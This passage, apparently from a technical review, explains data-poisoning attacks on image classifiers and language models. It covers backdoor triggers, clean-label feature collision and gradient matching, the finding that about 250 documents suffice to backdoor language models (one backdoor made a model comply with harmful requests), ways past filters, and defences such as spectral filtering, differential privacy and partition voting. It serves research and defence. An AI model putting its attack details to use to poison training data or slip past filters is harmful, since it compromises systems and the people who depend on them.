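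A simplified version of their model shows the main effects. Suppose a linear model gives stop signs an average score of −1 and speed limit signs an average of +1, and decides by whether the score is positive. The attacker takes a share $\varphi$ of the training examples, all of them stop signs, adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ and labels them +1. Let $c$ be the model's coefficient for the trigger, and $s^2$ the variance that genuine images have in the same direction. With the rest of the model fixed, the part of the average squared loss that depends on $c$ is

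$$\varphi\,(2-c\alpha)^2 + s^2c^2, \qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad c = \frac{2\varphi\alpha}{\varphi\alpha^2+s^2}.$$

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, whose scores have to rise by 2. The second is the noise that the coefficient adds to every prediction. If $\varphi$ and $s^2$ are both 0.05, the coefficient is $2\alpha/(\alpha^2+1)$. It is 0.6 for a training trigger of strength 1/3, reaches its maximum of 1 at strength 1, and falls back to 0.6 at strength 3.

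Suppose the attacker's sticker has a strength of 1.5. If the model was trained with stickers of strength 1, this sticker raises a stop sign's average score from −1 to 0.5, and the attack works. If the model was trained with stickers of strength 3, it raises the score only to −0.1, and most stop signs are still read correctly. A strong training trigger lets the model fit the attacker's labels with a small coefficient, which has little effect when the trigger is weaker. But if the training trigger is very weak, the model can hardly distinguish it from natural variation.

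The formula also shows that a model is most exposed in directions where genuine images vary least. If the variance $s^2$ is four times as large, the coefficient never exceeds 0.5, and the same sticker fails on average whatever training trigger the attacker used. Where genuine images hardly vary, a large coefficient adds almost no error on them because it has little variation to amplify. The dark corner of the MNIST images is an extreme case, with a variance of zero.

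Flynn and colleagues let the whole model adjust and the number of features grow in proportion to the number of examples. The trigger's influence still rises and then falls. They prove this for squared loss and for a broad group of other convex losses, including the logistic loss. Their proof that the direction with the lowest variance is the most effective covers only squared loss. The proofs assume two classes with normally distributed features, and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes.

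Their experiments suggest that the effects also occur in deep networks. They trained ResNet-18 networks on two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5% of the images poisoned using a 2-by-2-pixel trigger. Averaged over 25 runs, attack success again peaked at a moderate training strength, and triggers along low-variance directions worked best. Two classes are a small test for a deep network, though, and the peak depends on the trigger's strength being fixed after training. If the attacker can use the same strength during and after training, the score in the simplified model rises by $2\varphi\alpha^2/(\varphi\alpha^2+s^2)$, which always increases with $\alpha$.

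A stronger training trigger also made the models more accurate on clean images. Apart from the trigger, the poisoned examples are ordinary stop signs with the wrong label, so they weaken the coefficients used for the real task. The better the trigger explains those labels, the less the other coefficients change. Weakening these coefficients reduces accuracy because they also contain random error from the limited training sample, which doesn't shrink with them. If everything shrank in proportion, the sign of the score would stay the same. In the CIFAR-10 data, Flynn and colleagues attribute about 20% of the variance of the scores to this random error. An attacker who chooses the training strength that makes the backdoor most effective therefore gives up a little clean accuracy.

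### Poison with correct labels

Targeted poisoning differs from a backdoor attack in that the attacker never touches the input that the model gets wrong. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who wants a security system that classifies pictures of luggage to pass one particular suitcase as safe.

The obvious method is to add a picture of the suitcase with the label "safe", but a person checking the labels might notice. Clean-label poisoning avoids this risk because the labels look correct.

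Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this with feature collision. A network turns an image $x$ into a list of features $f(x)$, and its last layer classifies those features. Let $t$ be the target, say a picture of a fish that the attacker wants the model to call a dog, and $b$ an ordinary picture of a dog. The poisoned picture minimises

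$$\|f(x)-f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2.$$

The first term gives the poisoned picture nearly the same features as the fish. The second keeps it looking like the dog, so people label it "dog". If the owner retrains only the last layer, the features don't change, and the layer has to put the poisoned picture on the dog side of its boundary. Because the fish has nearly the same features, it usually ends up on that side too.

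Shafahi and colleagues tried this on a network that told dogs from fish, with 1,800 genuine training pictures and one poisoned one. All 1,099 attempts, each with a different target, succeeded. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. The attack succeeded every time partly because the last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 pictures, so it could fit them all exactly and was certain to fit the poisoned one.

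The attack became much harder when training could change every layer, though the network still started from pretrained weights. Training adjusted the early layers until the poisoned dog had the features of a dog again, while the target kept its own, so one poisoned picture no longer worked. With 50 poisoned pictures, each made from a different picture and overlaid with a faint copy of the target, the attack got birds classified as dogs about 60% of the time. It got planes classified as frogs 53% of the time when the targets were random, and 70% when they were the planes the network had classified with the least confidence.

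These attacks also assumed that the attacker knew the model. Zhu (2019) noted in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that researchers had until then shown clean-label poisoning only when the attacker had complete knowledge of the model. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first success against deep networks trained from random starting weights. It approximates the two-level optimisation problem from the previous section by following a few training steps at a time. Geiping and colleagues calculate that one MetaPoison attack took as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data.

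Their own method, gradient matching, needs only about as much as one pass, plus a trained network to work on. It starts from the attack that a label check would catch. If the target were in the training set with the attacker's label, its gradient would pull the parameters towards the wrong answer at every step. The attacker instead makes small changes to correctly labelled pictures until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction:

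$$\nabla L(\text{target, attacker's label}) \;\propto\; \sum_i \nabla L(\text{poisoned picture } i,\ \text{its own label}).$$

The changes can be tiny because their effects add up across examples. In a linear model, each example's gradient is proportional to its input. If 100 pictures labelled "safe" each contain the suitcase at 1% of its normal brightness, and the model's errors on them are about equal, the suitcase contributes about the same amount to their combined gradient as it would in one full picture labelled "safe". Nobody would see the suitcase in any of the 100 pictures. Deep networks aren't linear, so the attacker has to search for suitable changes, but the small effects add up in the same way.

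Gradient matching also avoids the weakness of feature collision, because it takes every layer into account. Geiping and colleagues used it against a ResNet-34 trained from scratch on ImageNet. They changed 0.1% of the training images, shifting each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker had to know the network's design, but not its starting weights or the order of the training images.

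### What an average success rate hides

Researchers usually try such attacks on randomly chosen targets and report the average success rate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at individual targets in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes and used gradient matching to try to make the model classify each image as each of the nine other classes in turn, with 1% of the training images poisoned. They repeated each of these 900 attacks eight times with new starting weights. The average success rate was 78.94%.

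If every attack had that chance of success, about 15% of them would have succeeded all eight times and about 1% would have succeeded less than 40% of the time. In fact, 58.67% succeeded every time and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time. Luck can't explain such a spread. Most attacks were close to certain, and a sizeable minority usually failed. (Eight successes out of eight don't prove certainty, since an attack that works 90% of the time has a 43% chance of achieving that.)

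An attack's success depends partly on how consistently a model trained on clean data classifies the target correctly. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly throughout training. Among planes, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 images most often classified correctly and 94% of the time on the 50 least often classified correctly. Success also depends on which wrong class the attacker chooses. For pictures of birds, average success ranged from 60% for the hardest class to 84% for the easiest.

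Some of the easy successes mean little, because models trained on clean data already misclassified the image. Attacks on one picture of a car succeeded 98.6% of the time, but clean models had recognised it in only 2.75% of their predictions. Across all classes, a clean model already gave the attacker's answer in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class. Xu and colleagues excluded these combinations when they compared wrong classes, but they don't say whether they did so for the original 900 attacks. The effect on those attacks' results is probably small, because the images weren't selected for being hard to classify.

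Xu and colleagues' score also works better for extremes than for typical images. Among 200 randomly chosen images of planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14. On TinyImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes, the images with the lowest scores were often the hardest to poison, the opposite of what they expected.

They conclude that researchers should judge attacks by the hardest targets, because security is about the worst case. That is a good test of what an attack can do, but for the model's owner, the worst case is the easiest target. The smuggler in the luggage example has one suitcase, and its picture may be almost certain to get through or almost certain to be caught. An attacker who only needs some dangerous suitcase to pass can pick an easy one, so the average success rate understates that attacker's chance of success.

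These figures also come from conditions that favour the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the network design and the training method. In 2021, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues compared poisoning attacks under common conditions and, according to Khan and Abusaqer, found that success can vary substantially with the training method, the network and the dataset. Xu and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that attacks perform far worse when attackers have to design their poison on a substitute model. Gradient matching seems more robust than earlier methods, since Geiping and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed other attacks on an early version of Schwarzschild's benchmark.

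Feature collision's success rate can vary greatly with the setting. It succeeded in all 1,099 attempts on dogs and fish. Xu and colleagues tried it on ten classes of CIFAR-10 images, again retraining only the last layer, and used only targets that clean models classified correctly at the end of training. It succeeded on 28.4% of the easiest targets and 1.2% of the hardest. The two experiments used different networks and images, so they don't show which change lowered the success rate.

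## How many poisoned examples an attack needs, and what memorisation has to do with it

Researchers have usually measured the size of a poisoning attack by its poison rate, the share of training examples the attacker controls. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors in language models by poisoning 0.1% of the training text. At a common ratio of 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of that would take about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

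Large training sets protect large models if an attack must poison a fixed share of the training data. If the attack instead needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, called the poison count, a large training set offers no protection and gives the attacker more places to plant them.

### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to find out which is true. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Thirty-six of them trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or twice as many. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran each combination three times. The backdoor was meant to make the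 model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

To measure success, they compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 already meant visibly garbled writing. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

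Experiments that used less compute gave a similar result. The researchers took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its training and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far.

They also tested fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Here the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and the language-switching backdoor, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

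The count is only nearly constant. For $m$ poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of size $n$, the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to the Llama results is

$$\text{success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{m}}.$$

Under this formula, an attacker needs only about 3.4 more poisoned examples when the training set grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, whatever success rate they want. The exact numbers are not very reliable. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes in the data can produce a different formula, and the one they fitted to GPT-3.5 Turbo predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, fewer than the experiments required.

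The figure of 250 doesn't hold for every attack either. In fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, cutting the learning rate (the step size of training) to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. More complicated behaviour may also take more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) likewise found in 161 fine-tuning runs that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data, but none of its backdoors took hold with fewer than 750.

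*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is far simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model Souly and colleagues trained was much smaller than frontier models. Their experiments make it more plausible that frontier models could be poisoned, but don't show that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour in one.

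These experiments also don't show that such a backdoor would survive the rest of a commercial model's training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. Earlier research on whether backdoors survive safety training had mixed results, and some of it found that they last longer in larger models.

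### Why clean data may not dilute the poison

The invoice attack described earlier needs more false invoices as the amount of genuine data grows, because genuine invoices directly contradict the false ones. The attacker needed 501 false invoices because the company had 500 genuine ones. With twice as much mail, the company would have had about 1,000 genuine invoices, and the attacker would have needed 1,001 false ones. A backdoor attack is different because a good trigger never appears in genuine text, so more genuine text adds no evidence against the backdoor.

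A rough calculation shows how the amount of clean data can drop out entirely. Suppose one parameter controls the response to the trigger, and only poisoned examples change it. Training passes once through $n$ clean and $m$ poisoned examples in batches of $B$, with learning rate $\eta$, and each poisoned example has a gradient of about $g$. The parameter's total movement is then

$$\underbrace{\frac{n+m}{B}}_{\text{steps}}\times\underbrace{\frac{mB}{n+m}}_{\text{poisoned examples per step}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\eta g}{B}}_{\text{movement per poisoned example}} = \frac{\eta\, m\, g}{B}.$$

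A larger training set makes poisoned examples rarer in each batch, but it also means more batches, and the two effects cancel. The formula also predicts that a lower learning rate requires more poison, as Souly and colleagues found. But for a learning rate 16 times lower, it predicts 16 times as much poison, and they needed only 4.5 times as much, so the formula leaves something out. It also can't explain why the Pythia model needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them were in the same batch. The researchers suggest that learning the backdoor takes a certain number of successive updates.

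The content of the clean data can matter much more than the amount. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo further on German questions with English answers, which oppose the planted habit of answering in German. A hundred of these examples brought the attack's success rate below 30%. In the Llama experiments, they increased the number of harmless instructions a hundredfold, but these have no bearing on refusing harmful requests. They always kept the number of harmful requests paired with refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples. The result therefore shows that adding unrelated data hardly weakens the attack, but it doesn't show what adding many more refusals would do.

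Clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on a small poisoned set may fail to learn the backdoor, but learns it reliably when the same poisoned examples are mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. If every example contains both the trigger and the planted behaviour, nothing in the data shows which feature of the input calls for that behaviour. Clean examples without the trigger show that the trigger does. Someone who tested the poisoned examples by training a model on them alone would therefore underestimate the danger.

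### How strong the trigger has to be

When genuine inputs do vary in the direction of the trigger, the poisoned share $\varphi$ matters again, and the attacker can make up for a smaller share with a stronger trigger. In the simplified stop-sign model of the previous section, if the sticker has the same strength $\alpha$ during and after training, its effect depends on the attacker's choices only through $\varphi\alpha^2$. With a poisoned share 100 times smaller, the sticker has to be 10 times stronger to have the same effect.

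Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, derive this trade-off for models with fixed features, where training can only reweight measurements that the designer chose in advance. Then they add the simplest possible learned feature, which squares the input's component in a direction $u$:

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c.$$

Without poison, the best value of $\beta$ in this setting is zero. With poison, and with $u$ aligned to the trigger, $\beta$ grows in proportion to $\varphi\alpha^2$ while $\varphi$ is small. A triggered input multiplies $\beta$ by another $\alpha^2$, so the effect on the score depends on $\varphi\alpha^4$. The attacker can therefore get the same effect with 100 times less poison by making the trigger only $100^{1/4}$, or about 3.2, times stronger. In both cases, the loss of accuracy on clean inputs is negligible when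 the poisoned share is small.

Seddik and Seddik measured this difference on artificial data with the same averages and covariances as two classes of MNIST digits. When they poisoned 1% of one class with a trigger of strength 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against the model with the squared feature and 15% of the time against the linear one. They also trained a neural network with and without feature learning, on artificial data and three image collections. Attacks on the version that learned features worked with a weaker trigger at every poison rate they tried.

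They present their theory as a counterpart to the near-constant count in language models. It partly fits that finding, since it shows that an attacker can make up for a very small share of poison with a modestly stronger trigger if the model learns features. But the theory doesn't predict a constant count. The poisoned share fell by a factor of about 22 between the smallest and largest models of Souly and colleagues. Under the theory, the trigger would have to be 2.2 times as strong to compensate in a model that learns features, or 4.7 times as strong in one with fixed features. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout and saw no drop in the attack's success.

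The theory also assumes unlimited training data, so it deals with the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. Seddik and Seddik leave training on finite samples to later research. They assume that the learned feature aligns with the trigger, although they report that training by gradient descent aligned it fairly well. The poison rates in their main tests ran from 1% to 36%, thousands of times higher than those in the language models' training data. It also isn't obvious what it would mean for a trigger phrase to be 2.2 times stronger.

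### Spare capacity

A backdoor built from 250 documents isn't strictly memorisation, because it doesn't depend on any single example. Removing one document would probably make little difference, since the model could learn the same rule from the other 249. The attack that used one poisoned picture to make a network call one fish a dog is much closer to memorisation. *Winter Soldier* (2025) notes that language models can memorise training text if they have enough capacity and the text is repeated often enough, and that attackers can exploit this.

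Both kinds of attack require the model to have room for something besides the genuine task. Manoj and Blum (2021) make this precise in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They start with the correct classifier and consider groups of inputs that never occur in genuine data. A model class can memorise $k$ such groups if it can give them any combination of labels without changing any prediction on genuine data. The largest possible $k$ is the memorisation capacity.

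If 100 pixels are dark in every genuine image, a linear classifier can give each of those pixels any weight without changing its output on genuine images, so its capacity is at least 100. If genuine images instead fill the whole space of possible inputs, the classifier has no such freedom, and its capacity can be zero. Capacity in this sense depends on the data as well as on the number of parameters.

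Manoj and Blum prove that, in their setting, a backdoor attack is possible if and only if the memorisation capacity for the triggers available to the attacker is at least 1. With a capacity of $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once. The number of poisoned examples sufficient for an attack doesn't depend on the number of clean ones, so the poisoned share can be arbitrarily small. Their proof appeared four years before the language-model experiments, but it doesn't predict the number 250, because the sufficient number grows with the VC dimension of the model class, while Souly and colleagues found no growth with model size. The proof also assumes that some model in the class fits all the clean and poisoned examples perfectly, and that training finds such a model.

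Manoj and Blum don't quite prove that the capacity that lets a model learn rare cases also lets it learn rare poison. Feldman argued that memorising rare genuine cases can be necessary for accuracy. Manoj and Blum distinguish their idea from this kind of memorisation because poisoned inputs lie outside the genuine data. In principle, a model class could handle every rare genuine case and have no capacity for anything else, but its designer would have to know in advance what the rare cases look like. A developer who doesn't know this has to leave capacity for unfamiliar patterns in general, which an attacker can also use.

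### Which inputs need less poison

If memorisation makes poisoning easier, the easiest targets should be inputs for which the model relies on few training examples. Xu and colleagues found that images which models trained on clean data classify inconsistently during training are usually easier to poison, which is indirect evidence for this link.

To check whether the clean models were simply wrong or unsure about those images, Xu and colleagues compared two groups of plane pictures that the models recognised with over 99% average confidence at the end of training. During training, the models had classified the first group correctly 99.6% of the time and the second group 92.5% of the time. Attacks meant to get the pictures classified as birds succeeded 47% of the time in the first group and 91% in the second. So the models' predictions during training contained information about vulnerability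 that their final confidence didn't.

The difference also grows when fewer training images are poisoned. Nearly all attacks on dog pictures succeeded when 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images were poisoned. When 0.1%, or 50 images, were poisoned, attacks succeeded 66% of the time on the dog pictures classified least steadily and 26% on those classified most steadily. An attacker who can choose an easy target therefore needs fewer poisoned examples.

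This still doesn't measure memorisation, because an image can be unsteady when it is blurred or looks like another class, even if the training set contains many similar images. Xu and colleagues say underfitting is why the pattern doesn't hold on TinyImageNet, which has only 500 training images per class. A more direct test would be to remove small groups of training examples, see which predictions change, and check whether the same inputs are also the easiest to poison.

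### Would regularisation or early stopping help?

If poisoning uses spare capacity, limiting that capacity should make it harder. A small calculation shows that this works, but at a price. Suppose $m$ training examples share a feature that no other example has, and their scores have to rise from −1 to +1. The feature has the value 1 when present, its coefficient is $c$, and the rest of the model is fixed. With a ridge penalty $\lambda$, training minimises

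$$m\,(2-c)^2 + \lambda c^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad c = \frac{2m}{m+\lambda}.$$

The score becomes positive only if $c > 1$, which requires $m > \lambda$. Clean examples without the feature don't appear in the formula, so for a given penalty only the number of examples with the feature matters. With a penalty of $\lambda = 50$, a backdoor with 250 poisoned examples gets a coefficient of 1.67 and works. A rare but genuine type of case with 20 examples gets 0.57, and the model misclassifies it.

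To stop the backdoor, the developer would need a penalty of at least 250, and the model would then fail on every genuine group of this kind with fewer than 250 examples. If the penalty grows with the training set, the attacker has to poison a fixed share of the set, but every rare group also has to make up that share for the model to learn it. The penalty applies equally to poisoned and genuine examples, but it is still useful against poison that is rarer than anything the developer wants the model to learn. Differentially private training had a similar drawback for the rare handwritten 8s.

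Manoj and Blum describe a case where a limit does better. Suppose a linear classifier can separate the genuine data with a margin $\gamma$, and the trigger shifts an input by no more than $\gamma$. The developer requires every training example to score at least 1 on the side of its label, and limits the length of the weight vector to $1/\gamma$. Adding the trigger can then change a score by at most

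$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\times\gamma = 1,$$

whereas taking an example from a score of +1 to −1 requires a change of 2. The model can't satisfy the requirement on both the genuine and the poisoned examples once there are enough of each, so some training loss remains. If the developer knows that clean data would leave none, this reveals the tampering. Real datasets usually contain ambiguous cases and honest labelling mistakes, which leave some training loss anyway, and an attacker may be able to use a larger trigger.

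Early stopping looks less promising against backdoors. According to *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), models generally learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones. That is plausible, because a trigger looks the same in every poisoned example and always goes with the same answer, while genuine examples of a class vary. In the calculation above, without the penalty, gradient descent learns a feature at a speed proportional to the number of examples that have it, so it would learn a trigger with 250 examples 12.5 times as fast as a genuine feature with 20. A developer who stopped training before the model learned the trigger would also stop before it learned the rare genuine feature.

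## Defences against poisoned data, and what they cost

A developer can defend against poisoned data before it enters the training set, when cleaning the set, during training, or when testing the finished model. Nearly every defence lowers accuracy, discards some genuine data or adds computing time, and each works only against attackers who are limited in particular ways.

### Controlling what enters the dataset

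Provenance is the record of where each example came from and who has changed it since. The hashes described earlier provide part of this record, because they reveal whether someone swapped a picture after publication. They don't help if the attacker poisoned the picture before the publisher computed its hash.

Access control limits who can change examples and labels, and logs each change. Requiring a second person to approve edits makes it harder for an insider to act alone. Access control can't keep out people whose contributions the developer wants, such as users who report spam. But if an account turns out to have supplied false labels, the developer can use the log to remove everything from that account and retrain, without having to recognise each bad example.

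Copying articles at random times can help protect sources that anyone can edit. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who can predict Wikipedia's snapshot schedule would succeed with 6.5% of bad edits, and so would need about 3,800 attempts to get 250 into a snapshot. Suppose instead that Wikipedia copied each article at a random moment in a 30-day month, and that volunteers undid every bad edit after ten minutes. Each edit would then have a one in 4,320 chance of being copied, and the attacker would need about a million attempts. Holding each snapshot for a day so that volunteers could correct it would help less. By the same researchers' estimates, the attacker would need only about five times as many attempts as with the predictable schedule alone.

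### Filtering out suspicious examples

The simplest filters remove isolated examples. They work against crude poison, such as the single extreme point that ruined a regression line, but they would have kept the tightly clustered poison that Gulciftci and Gursoy detected with distance checks.

Brandon Tran and colleagues proposed a more general method in 2018, called spectral signatures. It has five steps:

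1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. For each label, collect the features that the network computes for the examples with that label, and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which these features vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction, and remove the examples with the highest scores.
5. Train a new network on the rest.

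The method works if the poison creates more variation than nature does. Suppose a share $\varphi$ of the examples with one label are poisoned, and the trigger shifts their features by a distance $\Delta$ in a direction where genuine examples have variance $v$. The total variance in that direction is

$$v + \varphi(1-\varphi)\,\Delta^2.$$

With $v=1$, $\Delta=5$ and 10% poison, the variance along the direction of the poison is 3.25. If genuine features have a variance of at most 2 in any other direction, the method picks the right direction. Along it, the poisoned examples lie on average 4.5 from the overall mean, and the genuine ones 0.5 on the other side. With 1% poison, the variance is only 1.25, so the method picks a direction of natural variation instead and removes genuine examples that are unusual.

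A later filter, SPECTRE, addresses this by first rescaling the features so that genuine examples vary equally in every direction. A variance of 1.25 in one direction then stands out against 1 in the others. To do the rescaling, the filter has to estimate how genuine examples vary, using data that already contain the poison. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested SPECTRE against four clean-label backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, each poisoning 10% of one class. SPECTRE cut one attack's success rate from 91% to 12% but left another's at 90%.

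Filters that rely on statistics for a whole class are also less reliable when some classes are much larger than others. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, shrank nine of the ten classes in MNIST and planted a backdoor. One standard filter, activation clustering, splits each label's examples into two groups and flags the smaller. It found 61.8% of the poisoned images when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, 31.5% when it was 100 times the size, and 0.1% at 200 times. Another filter found all the poisoned images at 100 times, but also flagged 84.3% of the clean ones.

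Lin and colleagues' method tests each example separately by adding random noise to an image and measuring how much the model's predicted probabilities change. A trigger usually keeps the prediction steady, so the probabilities tend to change less for poisoned images. The method uses clean images to set the threshold, which gives a probabilistic limit on false alarms, and it is proven to detect poisoned images that meet a certain condition. It needs images known to be clean and a first model that has already learned the backdoor. A 5% false alarm rate on 50,000 genuine images would also discard 2,500 of them, which may be many times the number of poisoned ones.

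### Starting from a few verified examples

Filtering can be much more accurate if someone has already confirmed a few poisoned examples. Han and colleagues start from 22 CIFAR-10 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different image collection turns every image into a list of features. For each remaining training image $i$, the method calculates

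$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if the verified image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number $\tau$ controls how much the most similar images dominate. The method removes any image that scores at least 0.5. An image equally similar to all 22 would score only 0.09, so the method removes only images much closer to the poisoned pair. It fits no parameters to the 22 images and therefore can't overfit them as a trained detector would.

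Han and colleagues tried this on three targeted clean-label attacks, including feature collision and gradient matching, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. On average, the method found more than 480 of the 500 and removed between 769 and 995 images in total. Filtering cut the success rate of gradient matching from 75–100% to 0–5%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

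In the gradient-matching tests, accuracy also fell from about 95% to 90%. Lost data probably explains little of that, because accuracy fell just as much with a rival filter that removed only about 205 images. Another rival, EPIC, matched the 5% attack success rate in one test but discarded about 20,000 images, 40% of the dataset. It removed only about 60 of the 500 poisoned images, fewer than random removal would have caught, so a low attack success rate doesn't prove that a filter found the poison.

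Filtering worked less well against backdoors. It cut the success rates of the four attacks from 90–94% to 13–46%. One competing filter cut them to 5–10%, but the resulting models were only 46–55% accurate.

The hardest part may be getting the two verified poisoned images. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images of this kind. If 1% of the images are poisoned and an inspector recognises 14% of those, finding two takes about 1,400 inspections on average. The choice of clean examples also matters. The method wrongly removed about 200 clean images when Han and colleagues picked the examples evenly across classes, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when they picked them at random.

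### When the attacker knows the filter

Every filter relies on some difference between poisoned and genuine examples, and an attacker who knows that difference can try to remove it. Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang showed that attackers can get past filters this way on simple classification tasks.

Suppose a filter removes every example more than 3 units from the average of its class, and a class has 100 genuine examples with an average of 0. An attacker who adds ten examples at 3.3 moves the average to 0.3, so the ten are exactly 3 units away and the filter keeps them. The filter still limits the damage, because examples at 3.3 do less harm than examples at 100 would, but it doesn't detect the attack. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that their poisoning of language models survived all 11 data-level defences they tested.

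### Limiting the damage during training

A developer can train in a way that limits the influence of poisoned examples, instead of trying to find them. One robust method, trimming, fits the model, ignores the examples with the largest errors, and fits again. In the earlier regression example, 100 genuine points had $x=1$ and $y=1$, and one poisoned point at $x=10$ and $y=-10$ pulled the slope from 1 to 0. At slope 0, the poisoned point has an error of 10 and each genuine point has an error of 1, so trimming removes the poisoned point and restores the slope to 1.

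If the poisoned point is at $x=1{,}000$ and $y=-1{,}000$, however, the first fit has a slope of almost exactly −1. The poisoned point's error is 0.2, while each genuine point's error is 2, so trimming discards a genuine point. Of all the lines fitted to 100 of the 101 points, the correct line still has the smallest error, but the search starts too far away to find it. Starting from the median of the individual points' slopes would avoid the problem here.

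Differential privacy, in its strictest form, limits how much poisoned data can change the result of training. Changing one training example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\epsilon}$, so changing $k$ examples can multiply it by at most $e^{k\epsilon}$. Suppose clean training has a 1% chance of producing a model that passes a smuggler's suitcase as safe. With $\epsilon=0.1$, ten poisoned examples can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, but at 47 examples the limit exceeds 100% and no longer offers any protection. With $\epsilon=3$, which needs much less noise, one poisoned example can raise the chance to 20%, and the limit exceeds 100% at two. Strong protection therefore requires more noise, which harms rare groups as described earlier.

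*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a tighter analysis of the usual private training method and covers an attacker who changes both the training data and the input to the finished model. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) instead calculates how far poisoned examples could push the result of training. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) report in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that limits on a network's parameters can become too loose to be useful after a few training steps, especially with many classes.

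### Voting over separate parts of the data

A certificate is a proof that a prediction can't change if the attacker alters at most a stated number of training examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains one by splitting the training set into separate parts, training a model on each and taking a vote. Each example's content determines which part it goes to, so adding or removing one example affects only one part and so only one vote.

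If the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the prediction survives at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1-n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions. Suppose 1,000 models vote 700 to 200, with 100 votes for other answers. In the worst case, each poisoned example turns one vote from the winner to the runner-up. After 250 of them the vote is tied at 450 each, so the prediction survives 250 if the winner also wins ties, and 249 if not. Changing an existing example counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the new version may land in a different part. The certificate therefore covers about 250 added examples but only about 125 altered ones.

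The developer can calculate this from a dataset that may already contain poison. If the attacker made no more changes than the certificate allows, training on the clean data would have given the same prediction, though that prediction may still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

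The drawback is that each of the 1,000 models trains on only a thousandth of the data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The last column shows how many insertions or deletions at least half of the test images can withstand and still be labelled correctly.

| Data | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
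| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
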